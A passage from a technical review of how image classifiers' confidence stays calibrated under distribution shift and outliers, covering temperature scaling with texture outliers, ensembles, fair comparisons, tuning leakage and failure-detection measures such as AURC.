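| 20% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| 40% | 28.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |

The last three shares come from the Outlier Exposure tests, CIFAR-8-2, and the six-class split of CIFAR-10. Model A beats model B in the first two settings and loses in the third. The model that always gives 76% beats both in the first two, although its confidence doesn't help identify which images are outliers.

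A proper scoring rule penalizes the constant model. One such rule treats the confidence as a forecast of being right and takes its mean squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 20% outliers, model B scores 0.064, model A 0.136 and the constant model 0.182, the reverse of their order by ECE. The scores still depend on the share of outliers, and model A does better than model B when fewer than about 5% of the images are outliers.

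The outlier shares in the table are not estimates of how often a user will meet an outlier. If a paper reports ECE separately for known classes and outliers, readers can work out the ECE for a share closer to their own, at least when the two groups rarely fall in the same confidence bin.

### Outliers in the calibration set

The largest of these comparisons tests calibration on natural shifts instead of outliers. Roschewitz and colleagues used eight tasks:

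- two sets of ImageNet classes whose subclasses change between training and test, for example to other breeds of dog;
- animals photographed by camera traps in new places;
- photographs in training and drawings, paintings or clip art at test time;
- tumour detection on Camelyon17;
- chest X-rays, retinal photographs and mammograms from other hospitals or scanners.

They trained 420 models. Of these, 240 started from random weights, one for each combination of six network designs, five training methods and eight tasks. The other 180 started from foundation models (networks pretrained on very large datasets), four for the natural images and five for the medical ones.

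The main experiment changed only the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures from the Textures dataset, equal to about 10% of the calibration images. They gave each texture the uniform label, 1/K for each of K classes, and fitted the temperature on the combined set. For one texture with logits z₁ to z_K, the loss at temperature T is

log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T) − z̄/T

where z̄ is the mean of the logits. This falls steadily as T grows, so every texture pulls the temperature up, whatever it shows. The higher temperature then lowers confidence on all images.

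Across the eight tasks, calibration methods that used textures calibrated best under shift, by both ECE and Brier score. A statistical test comparing ranks over all combinations of task and network confirmed the difference. The result held whether the task's images resembled textures, as photographs do, or looked entirely different, as X-rays do. This makes sense for temperature scaling, because the textures can affect the test only through a single number, the temperature.

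The formula also explains why raising the temperature makes a network underconfident on ordinary test images if it was already calibrated on them. Roschewitz and colleagues saw a trade-off between in-distribution and shifted calibration on five of the eight tasks, and calibration methods that used textures sometimes had much higher ECE on the ordinary images. Training a model to have low confidence on outliers helps it detect them, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that this may similarly worsen calibration on ordinary images that are hard to tell from outliers.

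The result reversed for ensembles, which Roschewitz and colleagues built by averaging the predictions of three randomly chosen models. Adding textures to the calibration set often made the ensembles worse calibrated under shift, for instance on retinal photographs, mammograms and Camelyon17, and worsened calibration even more on ordinary test images. This is probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree, and the textures lower it further. The best procedure for ensembles was to fit an ordinary temperature to each member and then average. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave better calibration on ordinary images but worse under shift.

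After temperature scaling or a similar correction, no training method in the study was consistently better than standard training. Without any correction, a combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Entropy regularisation is another name for the confidence penalty in the rank table. In Han and colleagues' results on Camelyon17, label smoothing alone ranked ninth and the confidence penalty alone ranked seventh.

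The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Roschewitz and colleagues found that neither ingredient alone worked as consistently as the two combined. They used one fixed strength for each, chosen by average calibration on ordinary test images, whereas Han and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy. A statement such as "label smoothing harms calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the smoothing strength, the correction applied afterwards and the test set.

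Two further results favour simple methods. Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated under shift, whichever correction was applied, and a comparison by model size suggested that pretraining was the cause. The distance-based temperature of Tomani and colleagues had reduced ECE somewhat on corrupted images. Here it clearly helped on mammograms, but it made some corrections worse on Camelyon17 and changed little on several other tasks.

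### Fair access to outliers

A method that has seen outliers has an advantage over one that hasn't, and a comparison can mistake this for a better algorithm. Energy-based scaling, one of the methods in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, gives each image its own temperature:

T(z) = T₀ − θ₁ P₁(F) + θ₂ P₂(F), with F = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

T₀ is the ordinary temperature. F, the energy, is lower when the logits are larger. P₁ is a normal density fitted to the energies of correctly classified calibration images, and P₂ is a normal density fitted to the energies of misclassified images and outliers. When the weights θ₁ and θ₂ are positive, an image whose energy is typical of correct predictions gets a lower temperature and a higher confidence.

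Energy-based scaling is fitted with outliers, which temperature scaling normally doesn't get. Roschewitz and colleagues called such a comparison "unfair" and gave every method the same textures as outliers. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well, with no statistically significant difference between the methods, so the advantage of energy-based scaling had come from the outliers and not from the energy formula.

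Equal access to outliers is not enough if the same outliers also appear in the test. Textures is often used as a test set too, so a model calibrated on it needs a different outlier test. The study avoids this problem because its shifted test sets contain only images of known classes. On CIFAR-8-2, however, every method trains on the outlier classes, so access is equal but the test contains no new outlier classes.

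Other methods use unlabelled images from the test domain. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, start from a condition for calibration to survive covariate shift. Take all images to which the model gives the same probabilities. The true probability of each class, averaged over these images, must be the same before and after the shift:

E_source[ P(Y = k | X) | S = s ] = E_target[ P(Y = k | X) | S = s ]

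where X is the image, Y its class, and S the vector of predicted probabilities. For example, suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on a group of images, half of them clear pictures that it gets right 95% of the time and half of them blurry ones that it gets right 65% of the time. Its accuracy on the group is 80%. If only blurry pictures get that confidence after the shift, accuracy falls to 65%. If the new pictures look quite different but the average stays at 80%, the model is still calibrated. A visible change in the images is therefore a poor guide to how much calibration will suffer.

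Dong and colleagues' training loss penalises differences between the two averages. Since the true probabilities are unknown, a second classifier on the same network estimates them for both domains. That classifier learns from labelled source images, so if it is overconfident on images from the new domain, the loss carries the same error. The method also needs images from the new domain before training ends. A hospital could supply unlabelled slides, but nobody can collect examples of every unexpected object in advance. A table comparing this method with ordinary temperature scaling should show which of them used the extra images.

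### Tuning on the test shift

Information about the shift can also leak in through a method's settings. If researchers choose the temperature, the smoothing strength or the number of outliers by looking at ECE on the shifted test set, they can make confidence match accuracy there even when the method would fail under another shift. The constant model above is an extreme case. Anyone who knows that 20% of the test set is outliers and that the classifier is 95% accurate on the rest can set every confidence to 76% and get an ECE of zero.

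Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the smoothing and entropy strengths for all tasks, because a user can't see the shifted images in advance. However, they tried several amounts of textures and chose 10% because it gave a good balance between in-distribution and shifted calibration for most methods and datasets. The shifted images therefore influenced this choice, although using a single value for all eight tasks leaves little risk of overfitting. The best amount also varied between datasets, so 10% may be a poor choice for a new one.

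Tuning on one shift and testing on another is safer, as with the fourth and fifth hospitals in Camelyon17, but it only works if the two shifts have something in common. *MVC-Bench* gives reason for doubt, since the method best calibrated on one medical dataset was often not the best on another.

### Failure detection as an alternative test

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues for judging confidence scores by how well they identify a classifier's mistakes, and treats calibration as a separate task. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person needs scores that rank wrong answers below right ones, but those scores need not be accurate probabilities.

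They object to outlier detection for a similar reason. A detector gets credit for accepting an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, and it can lose credit for accepting an unusual one that the classifier gets right. It also isn't clear whether a corrupted photo of a cat or a slide from a new hospital should count as an outlier, whereas it is clear whether the classifier was right as long as the image has a valid label.

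Their preferred measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one sorts the predictions by confidence and accepts them one at a time, starting with the most confident. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among those. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For example, if five predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average about 0.20. If the two wrong predictions were ranked last, the average would be 0.13.

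Unlike AUROC for detecting mistakes, AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy. A method that made the classifier commit more obvious mistakes could raise its AUROC, because those mistakes are easy to detect. Its AURC would normally get worse, because the extra mistakes add to the risk.

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research fields on Camelyon17, corrupted CIFAR images, held-out classes, external outliers and two other collections. No specialised score beat plain confidence across the whole range of tests. Methods designed for outlier detection did best only on images from very different datasets, often by small margins. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because it uses the better result from ordinary confidence and confidence averaged over 50 passes with dropout.

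On Camelyon17, the ranking of those two baselines reversed between the training hospitals and the new one. For a vision transformer, averaging over dropout gave a slightly lower AURC at the training hospitals, where both values were below 0.0001. At the new hospital, AURC was 0.304 with dropout and 0.063 without. A method that trains the network with an option to abstain showed a similar reversal on a convolutional network. At the training hospitals, its AURC was 0.004, compared with 0.010 for plain confidence. At the new hospital, its AURC was 0.218, compared with 0.143 for plain confidence. Rankings can therefore depend on the split with AURC as well as with ECE, and Jaeger and colleagues recommend testing on many datasets.

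Failure detection and calibration measures can also rank methods differently on the same images. In Han and colleagues' results on Food-101, dual focal loss had an ECE of 0.8% and inverse focal loss 7.6%, but inverse focal loss had the lower AURC, 2.47% against 2.74%. Somewhat more than half of the AURC gap comes from inverse focal loss's higher accuracy, and the rest from its better ranking of right answers above wrong ones by confidence.

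Even the number format affects failure detection. When a network's confidences are very close to 1, rounding may turn several different values into exactly 1, making them indistinguishable. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that the AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit ones. Rounding 0.99999999 to 1 barely changes ECE.

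### What a calibrated probability adds

Failure detection doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, as models A and B show. Both give every known-class image higher confidence than every outlier, so they separate the two equally well at any given share of outliers. But suppose a clinic sends every case below 90% confidence to a doctor. The doctor would see only the outliers with model A but every case with model B, because model B's confidence on known classes is 80% even though it is right about them 95% of the time.

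The clinic could choose a different threshold for model B, such as 50%, but it would need labelled cases like those it will meet. A threshold fitted at one hospital may let through too many mistakes at the next. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) calls well-calibrated confidence "a core requirement for selective prediction", where a model may decline to answer. This claim is too strong if someone can fit the threshold on suitable cases, but reasonable when the threshold comes from costs. If a missed error costs twenty times as much as a doctor's review, the model should hand over a case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. That rule works only if the model's confidence matches its actual chance of being right.

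Probabilities are also useful when no case is handed over. Dong and colleagues give the example of a doctor, for whom a 70% probability of cancer is more useful than the label "cancer" alone. The doctor can combine the probability with a test result or a family history, which isn't possible with a score that only ranks patients. Correcting for a lower tumour rate at a new hospital also requires probabilities.

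A score made for ranking can be converted into a probability. Jaeger and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that maps the score to the probability that the prediction is correct. Several alternative scores then had competitive calibration errors. But the curve is fitted on a calibration set, so it has the same problem under shift as temperature scaling.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* describes a compromise called selective calibration. The model abstains when the estimated gap between its confidence and accuracy is large, but it may still answer when its confidence is low. Predictions made with 55% confidence are acceptable if they are right 55% of the time, whereas ordinary failure detection would reject them among the first. However, selective calibration relies on the model's estimate of its own calibration error, which may also be wrong on unfamiliar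 images.
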